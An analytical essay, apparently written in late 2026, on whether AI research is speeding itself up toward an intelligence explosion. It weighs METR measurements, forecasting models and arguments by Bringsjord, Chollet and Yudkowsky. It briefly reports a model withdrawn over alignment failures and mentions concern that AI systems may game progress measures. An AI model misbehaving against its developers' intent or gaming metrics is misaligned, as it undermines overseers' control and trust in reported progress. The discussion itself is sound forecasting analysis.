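The simplest way to forecast a date is to assume that a trend will continue. AI tests make this difficult because models soon get nearly everything right, and researchers then have to write a harder test whose scores aren't comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoided this problem. METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from steps that take a software developer a few seconds to research problems that can take an expert eight hours. It measured each task's difficulty by how long skilled people took, which let it give every model a time horizon.

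A model's time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model, released in late 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but 27 minutes at 80%.

METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* argued from revised figures that they were now growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. The table shows how long it would take, starting from Claude Opus 4.5, to reach tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours).

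| Success rate | If the horizon doubles every 7 months | If it grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 years | 1½ years |
| 80% | 5 years | 2½ years |

The same model can therefore support a date of mid-2027 or late 2030. The post predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of computing.

Time horizons also become harder to measure as they get longer. To find out whether a model can do a month's work, researchers need many month-long tasks and an estimate of how long each would take skilled people. METR's uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5 already extended past 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. The Decoder mentions only 14 samples.

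The tasks also differ from most work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI systems would succeed half the time at some software tasks that would take a person years or decades, if the tasks needed few new ideas and the results could be checked easily and with few resources. For a 90% success rate, it predicted tasks that would take a person only hours or days. A forecaster who extends the trend for such tasks learns little about when AI systems will choose good research questions.

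### Modelling the automation of research

The AI Futures Project's model is meant to include the effect of AI on AI research. The project says the original version used time horizons to set the amount of "effective compute" needed for an automated coder. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. In the model, progress speeds up as AI systems take over more of the research, so the next milestone arrives sooner.

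In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues compared this model with several simpler methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI systems' "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
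| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the speed-up estimated for November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates are fairly close together, but the methods aren't independent. Most use figures that Anthropic reports about itself or that METR found there, so an error in those figures would affect several rows at once.

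The last row needs care because in August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the group now thinks had happened by November. Keeping only the runs that match the new figure is a reasonable way to update the forecast, but those runs will be wrong too if the surprise came from a measurement error or from something the model leaves out. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, the forecast moved later. They say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about why the model had failed.

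The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 had superintelligence arriving in 2027. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that an update at the end of 2025 moved the date to 2034, and that Kokotajlo's own forecast was "around 2030". Less than a year later, the *AI 2027* group was taking 2027 seriously again. This doesn't fit Bringsjord's complaint that the date only ever recedes, but moving by years in both directions within twenty months means the forecast has a wide margin of error.

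Experts' forecasts depend heavily on the question. In 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every occupation by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, but they should be close together because an occupation consists of tasks. Neither question was about what would happen after AI reached the human level.

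### What rising scores support

Steadily rising scores are evidence for Chalmers's first two premises. They show machines doing more of what people do and researchers extending the methods behind these gains. They are much weaker evidence for premise 3, because capability could rise just as fast if AI systems contributed nothing to research and companies bought more computers every year.

El Louadi made this point in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025). He argued that companies were making progress under human control by buying ever more computing power and data, and that the record contained "exactly zero instances" of the explosion Good described. He was right that smooth growth driven by spending isn't an explosion.

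Some of his evidence was weaker. He noted that the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending grew almost fivefold. But scores cannot exceed 100%, and GPT-4 had already scored 86% in 2023, so another 16-point gain was impossible. He also wrote that every experiment in self-improvement had stalled after a cycle or two, but six months earlier Zhang and colleagues had reported large gains over 80 rounds with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

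El Louadi's most testable claim was that AI progress showed no acceleration of the kind self-improvement would cause. A year later, there was some evidence of such acceleration.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI companies have published figures on how much of their work AI does. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites Anthropic's claim that its model Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged in May.

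Neither figure measures speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller if people spend time checking the results, or larger if AI also helps with the other 74%.

METR tried to measure the speed directly by spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing researchers, and published its report on 5 November. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

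METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and adding 80% of that increase to 1 gives 1.72, consistent with the speed-up of about 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the overall acceleration could be from 1.3 to 3. If AI's share was 80% throughout that range, the speed-up from AI alone would be between 1.24 and 2.6.

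In May, METR (2026) had already judged that the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a small staff survey and did not account for the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR also thought that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

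### How good is the evidence?

Hardly anyone outside METR and Anthropic can check the November findings, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to speed up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was about to go public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

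METR also acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other tasks. It added that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to the normal rate look like acceleration.

Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale, as in Hutter's chess example. If three successive models score 10, 20 and 40, the gain doubles from 10 points to 20 but stays at 100% in percentage terms. METR compared two periods on one index, which is better than comparing different tests, but another reasonable index might not show the pace doubling.

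In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) questioned how much of the acceleration came from AI. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier post, but then noticed that METR had ruled out faster growth only in the compute used for training, not in the compute used for experiments. If experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt implies that progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks such growth is likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. He expects that help from AI and faster growth in experimental compute contributed about equally to the acceleration.

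He also doubted the staff's estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, but Tadepalli and others had used them to show that AI could account for the whole acceleration. He had assumed a more modest speed-up of seven times per researcher, and later worked out the implications of even that figure.

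His figures fit the assumption that a team's speed rises with the square root of its size. A team one forty-ninth as large would then be a seventh as fast, so if AI made each person seven times faster, the smaller team would match the full team working without AI. By this reasoning, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers rather than give up its best AI models. Tadepalli suspected that Anthropic's researchers would disagree.

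OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the latest AI. The square root of 0.6 is about 0.77, so AI would have to make the remaining researchers only about 1.3 times as fast to make up for the loss. This is a useful check on the figure of 12, but the two aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's researchers were comparing the latest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than with no AI. The figure of 1.3 therefore leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

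So AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, though the speedup could be anywhere from modest to large. That is more than El Louadi found in the record a year earlier.

### From faster research to an explosion

AI can speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion. If help from AI cut the time capability takes to double from a year to six months, but never shortened it further, growth would be faster but still exponential. An explosion requires research to keep speeding up as AI improves.

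METR found that AI's contribution was growing, and staff estimates of their own productivity had doubled in a few months. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* also lists a series of rising estimates of the overall acceleration. Anthropic put it at 1.5 or more in a document about one model and at 1.7 in another, and METR then put it at 1.9. But METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The rise in the estimates therefore partly reflects METR's additional data, and may not show that the pace was still increasing.

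In September, before METR's report came out, Naam estimated in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On a simple reading, a loop sustains itself if each gain leads to another at least as large. If each gain leads to one only a fifth as large, the gains add up to 1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + … = 1.25, so the loop increases total progress by a quarter and then dies away. METR's findings suggest that the loop may be stronger than earlier data implied, but they don't establish that it is strong enough to sustain itself.

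GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, expects the loop to strengthen as automation spreads. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today. Full automation could add the equivalent of millions more because AI systems can be copied, and GovAI thinks preliminary evidence suggests this could outweigh diminishing returns. The argument concerns full automation, which hasn't happened. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

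METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

Even a runaway feedback loop in AI research might not produce machines better than people at everything. Tadepalli argues that METR's evidence bears on when AI will automate AI research, not on how soon that would lead to a system that beats top experts in every field. People who expect this second step to be slow often say that it needs data from outside AI research, such as the results of medical trials. This would be an example of what Chalmers called a correlation obstacle.

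Tadepalli also pointed to Google DeepMind, which he and many other observers had thought was falling behind because its internal models were weaker than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. By November its new models were competitive again. If better internal models already gave a company a large and growing advantage, DeepMind should have found it harder to catch up. He admits that DeepMind may still be behind on models it hasn't released.

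### Bringsjord's predictions of 2022

Sceptics have made testable predictions too. In 2022 Bringsjord predicted that no machine could solve his puzzle about apples and the seventh prime number. That year, Google researchers reported that a language model could solve more than half of a large set of school word problems when prompted to write out its reasoning. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 92% on the same set.

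Bringsjord could reply that the models had seen these problems, or very similar ones, during training. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI tested this by writing more than a thousand new problems of the same kind. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the best did about as well as on the old ones.

Bringsjord's second prediction was that no machine could write a coherent story from one sentence without plagiarism. In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Tuhin Chakrabarty and his colleagues gave three language models one-sentence plots from stories in *The New Yorker*. The models wrote complete stories, which expert writers compared with the originals using 14 tests of creativity. The models' stories passed a tenth to a third as many tests as the originals. Bringsjord was wrong that machines couldn't do the task, but the study supports his low opinion of their talent, at least for the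 models of 2023.

He also said that machines had never joined people in making meaningful contributions to mathematics. In December 2023 Google DeepMind published results from FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes programs and an automatic checker scores them. It found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, which anyone can check with a computer. The previous record was 496.

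Bauschard (2026) reports in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* that in late November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In the same week, OpenAI and Anthropic posted rival proofs of a 1979 conjecture that is the counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations with polynomials. Mathematicians can take months or years to check such proofs, so these remain claims. If the proofs are correct, they will be strong evidence that AI can contribute to mathematics at the highest level, but they won't show that it can design better AI.

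Bringsjord was more careful about the Turing test. He said that a machine would have to fool any judge over a long conversation, because anyone can arrange a short test that a chatbot passes. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute tests, which were too short to meet Bringsjord's standard.

These failures don't affect the theorem about Turing-level machines, because he didn't derive the predictions from it. He based them on a separate claim, that nobody can describe creativity or original reasoning precisely enough to program it. But engineers trained a network on a large amount of text, and the resulting program writes short stories, though nobody wrote down an algorithm for doing so. So the fact that people can't specify an ability is poor evidence that a computer can't have it.

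Bringsjord can still argue, as he did in the interview, that algorithms are finite and so can't handle the infinite sets that mathematicians study. But mathematicians' proofs about infinite sets are finite too. Computers can already check Georg Cantor's proof that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, step by step, without storing infinitely many of either.

### Slowdowns as defeaters

The forecasts for 2027 assume that nobody deliberately slows development down by much, so a deliberate slowdown could make them wrong without showing that AI systems can't improve themselves. A decision to stop would be what Chalmers calls a motivational defeater. In 2026 AI companies gave some early signs of what such a decision might look like.

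Mowshowitz's *AI #188* reports that OpenAI had to withdraw GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release, because of alignment failures, meaning that it did not reliably behave as its developers intended. The withdrawal delayed a product, but the research continued. The Random Archivist's *2027*, a personal blog post, reports that by mid-November OpenAI had rated a later version, Astra 6.2, as "High" in its capacity for AI self-improvement.

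In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve AI more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, The Indian Express reports, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of chip company Nvidia, disagreed. METR, which was collecting its data at Anthropic at the time, estimated that by October the company was still improving its models about twice as fast as before, so the call for a slowdown does not yet count as an obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

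A slowdown would affect near forecasts much more than Chalmers's argument. If companies halved their pace, a forecast of one year would become a forecast of two, but Chalmers allowed decades for each step after human-level AI. Only a halt lasting decades, or an agreement setting a permanent limit, would count as a defeater on his timescale.

The condition also makes the forecasts harder to score. If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher after a year of partial pauses, critics could say the forecast was wrong, and forecasters could reply that its condition was not met. Bringsjord's proposed bets would need a rule, agreed in advance, for how large a slowdown cancels them.

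## Is belief in a near singularity unsupported?

Bringsjord would still have an objection even if he lost every one of those bets. In 2012 he, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argued that people who believe in the singularity have no rational basis for doing so, while explicitly allowing that it might happen anyway. They called these believers fideists, a term from the philosophy of religion for people who think it right to believe some things without evidence, or even against it.

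They used "the singularity" to mean the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, as in Good's passage. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, a 2011 abstract of the argument, Bringsjord and Bringsjord allowed about a century for this. The charge therefore covers Chalmers's cautious dates as well as forecasts for 2027.

### Weighty, unseen and temporally removed

The three critics based their charge on a class of events that would matter enormously, are distant in time, and have never been observed. They took their main examples from Christian miracle claims and argued that the singularity belongs to the same class.

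Bringsjord and Bringsjord recognise only three views of what belief in something important and unseen requires. Rationalists require a deductive argument, and the strictest of them require a proof. Empiricists require direct perception. Fideists require neither. They argue that believers in the singularity must be fideists, because nobody has perceived it and the abstract arguments for it, in their view, fail. Some theologians and philosophers, including Kierkegaard, have defended fideism in religion, but Bringsjord and Bringsjord think it has no place in science.

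These three options leave out the way people usually form beliefs about the future. In February 2025 astronomers estimated a roughly 3% chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032, and within days they used better observations to cut the estimate to almost nothing. They could neither prove nor perceive such a weighty event years in advance, but they based their estimates on evidence rather than faith.

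If the critics count the astronomers as moderate rationalists, who accept an "evident" argument in place of a proof, then believers in the singularity might qualify too, and the dispute would be about how good the believers' argument is. That argument is weaker than the astronomers', because orbital mechanics has centuries of successful predictions behind it and no theory of AI progress does.

The abstract also included some evidence against the singularity: a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to use natural language. This was fair in 2011, but today's language models hold long conversations on almost any subject. The same kind of observation now favours believers in the singularity, at least on whether machines can reach the human level.

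In *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a forum thread that discussed the paper, one commenter objected to the word "fideist" because, if Bringsjord had to debunk arguments for the singularity, its believers must have had arguments. Thorstad, who is skeptical of the hypothesis, lists defences of it by Good, Solomonoff, Chalmers, Bostrom and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Any of these may be mistaken, but having a mistaken argument is different from having none. Frege's laws of logic turned out to be contradictory, but that doesn't mean he accepted them on faith.

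### Uncertain premises

To show that Chalmers's first premise isn't certain, the 2012 paper supposed that people are super-Turing while AI and the process of creating it are not.

The futurist Michael Anissimov replied, in a comment published with the paper, that he saw no basis for thinking people have such powers. He appealed to Occam's razor (the preference for simpler explanations) and to decades of research in cognitive science. He also pointed out that earlier claims about human uniqueness, such as the belief that people are separate from the animal kingdom, had failed. He argued that almost all cognitive scientists regard the mind as a collection of algorithms, and that by the Church-Turing thesis a Turing machine can run any algorithm.

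That last argument won't persuade Bringsjord, who denies that the mind is a collection of algorithms. The others are reasons to think the supposition improbable, and Chalmers needs to show no more than that, since he never claimed certainty.

Bringsjord and his co-authors judge an argument by its weakest link. That is too generous to an argument with several uncertain premises, because each one lowers the chance that all of them are true. Suppose Chalmers's first premise has an 80% chance of being true, and each of the other two has an 80% chance if the earlier ones are true. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The conclusion is then much less secure than any single premise, but a 51% chance of superintelligent machines would still be worth taking seriously.

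### Vinge's answer

Vinge also commented on the paper, saying that pure rationalism is of little use outside mathematics and that scientists combine reasoning with observations and experiments designed to disprove as much as possible. Predictions about future technology can rarely be tested this way, so he recommended that planners consider several scenarios, decide in advance which symptoms and benchmarks would point to each, and watch for them.

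Vinge wasn't surprised that there were no examples of superintelligence yet. He said AI had already passed some milestones that were not trivial "except as claimed to be so after they were attained". The critics had proposed another milestone, a system that reads the definition of a simple function in mathematical notation and writes a program to compute it. Vinge thought the computers of 2012 could probably do this about as well as people. Coding agents now do much harder work, such as making the changes to existing software that SWE-bench requires.

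Watching for signs of an intelligence explosion works only if those signs distinguish it from steady progress. We would expect to see better coding agents in either case. It would be more informative if equal improvements started to take less time, which is why METR's measurements now matter so much.

Vinge didn't mind if some of the people involved were "somewhat fideistic". He said that without such entrepreneurs there would be fewer failures, but the world would lose or postpone many wonderful innovations. He may be right, but he concedes part of the charge, since a belief can be useful to an entrepreneur without being supported by evidence.

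Planning for a scenario doesn't require believing in it. People insure houses that they don't expect to burn down. Mowshowitz similarly wrote in November 2026 that a plan is bad if it needs more time than an arrival in 2027 would leave, or if it has no fallback in case things take longer. The fideism paper set aside arguments like Pascal's wager, in which high stakes are supposed to justify belief without good evidence. Planners don't need such arguments, because high stakes can justify preparation on their own.

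### Does a probability need a proof?

Many of the 2026 forecasts are probabilities. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, so he didn't believe there would be one that year, and it would be odd to ask him to prove that there would. The charge of fideism, as a charge about belief, doesn't apply to him.

But he still needs a reason for the number. Anyone can say "45%" without evidence, and stating an opinion as a number doesn't make it scientific. Forecasters can justify their figures by giving the data and assumptions behind them. Others can then dispute these, as Tadepalli did with the estimates of AI's contribution to Anthropic's progress.

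Results can also help us judge forecasters, though one result doesn't settle much. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 45% chance and another gives it 5%. If it happens, that is strong evidence in favour of the first forecaster, who gave it nine times the probability. If it doesn't happen, that is weaker evidence in favour of the second, who gave that outcome only about 1.7 times the probability (95% against 55%). To compare them fairly, we need their records on many smaller predictions, such as when AI will pass particular tests. Even a good record on those would be only indirect evidence about an intelligence explosion.

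### Chollet and the no-free-lunch theorem

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the popular neural network software library Keras, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group he co-founded that is concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

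Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist. He cited the no-free-lunch theorem, which he took to mean that no problem-solving method does better than chance on average across all possible problems.

Coin tosses show why the theorem is true. Suppose the eight possible sequences of three tosses are equally likely and the first two tosses are heads. The sequence must be either HHH or HHT, so predicting either heads or tails will be right half the time. By the same reasoning, even after a thousand heads in a row, the next toss is as likely to be tails as heads, because a thousand heads followed by a tail was as likely from the start as a thousand and one heads.

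No method can beat chance in such a world, because past events are no guide to future ones. But anyone who saw a real coin land heads a thousand times would suspect that it had two heads. The real world has regularities, such as biased coins, repeating seasons and laws of physics, and a learner can exploit them without knowing in advance which ones it will meet.

One way to do this is Laplace's rule of succession. It starts from the assumption that the coin has some fixed chance of landing heads, and that every value of that chance is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, the probability that the next toss is heads is

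(M + 1)/(M + N + 2).

This gives 1/2 before any tosses, 5/6 after four heads, and 1,001/1,002 after a thousand heads.

Laplace's rule does slightly worse than guessing 50–50 every time if the coin is fair, but far better if the coin is biased. If 50 of 100 tosses are heads, guessing 50–50 gives the exact sequence about eight times as much probability as Laplace's rule does. If 90 are heads, Laplace's rule gives the sequence about 700 trillion times as much probability as guessing 50–50 does.

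Yudkowsky used Laplace's rule to explain what it means for one learner to be more general than another. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance does well only with coins that have that bias. Laplace's rule can learn the bias of any coin, but it misses patterns. If the tosses go HTTHTTHTT, it settles on a chance of about one in three for heads, while a person soon sees the pattern and expects heads next. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no computer can fully carry out, would find any pattern that a short program can generate, given enough data. Each successive learner does well in more of the environments that the real world is likely to contain.

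The theorem therefore doesn't rule out machines that are more intelligent than people in ways that matter. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it a trivial statement about random instances and was "profoundly annoyed" to see anyone use it to draw conclusions about AI. A commenter in the forum thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* argued similarly that superintelligent machines would be helpless in a completely random universe, but so would people, and our universe isn't completely random.

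Chollet is right that a learner needs some experience before it can deal with a particular problem. Yudkowsky accepted this but pointed out that it doesn't show whether the learner needs three days or three decades of experience. A forecast depends on that difference, which the theorem doesn't determine.

### Geniuses, civilisation and bottlenecks

The rest of Chollet's essay relies more on observation than on mathematics. He argued, for instance, that if the brain alone determined what a person could achieve, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world. Since they don't, he expected a machine with a superhuman brain to achieve no more than a smart person would.

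Yudkowsky replied that human brains are all very similar. John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, didn't have a brain 100 times the normal size or one that ran a million times faster. His career is poor evidence about whether a machine with those advantages could transform the world, because it would have looked much the same either way. This reply seems right. It removes Chollet's reason for thinking such a machine would be unimpressive, but it doesn't show what the machine could do.

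Chollet also argued that a single AI won't be able to build one better than itself, because no individual can build an AI. In his view, only a civilisation can, over a long time and with the help of books, computers and other people. Yudkowsky answered with examples from games. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat a team of thousands who discussed their moves online, which suggests that people don't combine their abilities very efficiently. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, took three days of play against itself to surpass what people had learned about the board game Go over many centuries.

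These examples refute the general rule that no single agent can outdo a civilisation, but a single agent may still be unable to do so in AI design. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games quickly, and the rules of Go immediately determined who had won each one, but an AI testing a new way of training large models may have to wait months for the result. Yudkowsky saw no sharp distinction between learning Go and learning to reason or do science, though he acknowledged that someone might find a counterargument.

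Chollet's third argument was that self-improving systems are already common and don't explode. Science gives people better tools for doing science, yet he thought it progressed at a roughly constant rate because other parts of the system become bottlenecks. He concluded that such systems can't grow exponentially in practice. Yudkowsky replied that world GDP has grown exponentially. This shows that sustained exponential growth is possible, but GDP has grown by only about 3% a year in recent decades, so it takes more than 20 years to double, which is too slow to call an explosion.

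Chollet and Yudkowsky came closest to a forecast when they discussed the speed of thought. Chollet claimed that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in AI design. Yudkowsky imagined researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster, and guessed that progress might be only 50 times as fast because experiments would still take time. He gave no calculation, but Davidson later put the speedup from an unlimited supply of AI researchers at a similar level, about 30 times. If either number is roughly right, both brains and experiments are major bottlenecks.

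Yudkowsky often tested an argument by asking whether it would also show that people can't be much more intelligent than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend on their environment too, and even the cleverest don't build rockets, yet people are much more intelligent. This is a good test for an argument that claims to establish impossibility, and several of Chollet's fail it. But the evolutionary step from chimpanzees to people doesn't guarantee that another step of that size is possible, or that machines could take it quickly. Yudkowsky said at the start that he was judging Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion. Even if he had refuted all of them, a critic could still have said that the explosion lacked support.

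### What Chollet has said since

In August 2025, Chollet cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI (AGI) from ten years to five, according to eWeek's *AI Skeptic Slashes AGI Timeline to 5 Years*. He had long said that language models only memorised and reapplied templates, but he thought that newer systems could adapt to unfamiliar problems while working on them. But according to the abstract of a talk later that year, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), large-scale pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, had "plateaued on true generalization".

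His change of mind concerns Chalmers's first premise. In an undated interview clip (AI Podcast Clips, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*), he said that self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing" but typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. It is consistent to expect AGI by about 2030 and no explosion afterwards.

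Chollet also helped to create ARC-AGI-3, a test that offers a way to check his views. It consists of simple video games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the organisation's standard software, which lets a model keep notes as it plays. The result supports Chollet's view that AI systems have begun to adapt to new situations, but it isn't direct evidence about bottlenecks in AI research.

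### The reasons people gave in 2026

By November 2026 most of the public argument concerned measurements and economics. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarised it. The sceptical case included Naam's arguments that AI can automate only short pieces of research and that returns diminish. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas had estimated a model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find. The opposing case included METR's report on Anthropic and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's comparison between AI research and mathematics, where AI had recently improved very quickly.

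None of these arguments relies on a theorem about what machines can compute, but that isn't evidence against the theorems or the objections built on them. Some of these writers may have considered and rejected such objections, and others may never have come across them.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) defended his prediction of superintelligence by 2030. One critic, Cindy Wu, had said the hard part of AI research is defining measures of progress that a system can't game. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cited a study he had commissioned of datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly through filtering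 and computer-generated text, which AI researchers can work on without expertise in other fields.

Wu's worry remains serious, since a precise measure can still reward the wrong thing. But Patel gave his reasons, named the evidence and replied to a critic, so "fideist" is the wrong word for him. Naam was equally open about his own view, writing that he could be wrong and that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

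### How far a possible proof should move a forecast

A forecaster who isn't sure whether an impossibility argument is sound can still take it into account. The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose she would give an intelligence explosion a 60% chance if she knew that the argument was unsound, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is sound. Her forecast should be

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 0% = 54%.

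The 10% reflects her doubts about the premises rather than the mathematics. She might be certain of Turing's theorem but see only a 20% chance that AI++ has to be super-Turing. If it does, she might see a 50% chance that Turing-level machines could never build it from physical parts. Multiplying the two gives 10%.

An argument that rules out only one route to an explosion should lower her forecast less. Suppose it applies only to systems that learn from their own output, and that this route accounts for 30% of her forecast, or 18 of the 60 percentage points. A 10% chance of losing those 18 points lowers her forecast by 1.8 points, to about 58%. This assumes that closing one route would not change the probability of the others.

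If she thought the original argument had a 1% chance of being sound, her forecast would fall from 60% to 59.4%. That change is too small to notice in a forecast this uncertain, so she might reasonably leave the argument out of a published model. If she gave it a 50% chance, her forecast would fall to 30%, and leaving it out would be a serious mistake.

An argument that an intelligence explosion can never happen lowers the forecast for every date by the same proportion. If a forecaster would otherwise give an explosion a 20% chance by 2030 and an 80% chance by 2100, a 10% chance that the argument is sound reduces these to 18% and 72%. Evidence that experiments take years, however, could cut the 2030 figure sharply while hardly changing the one for 2100.
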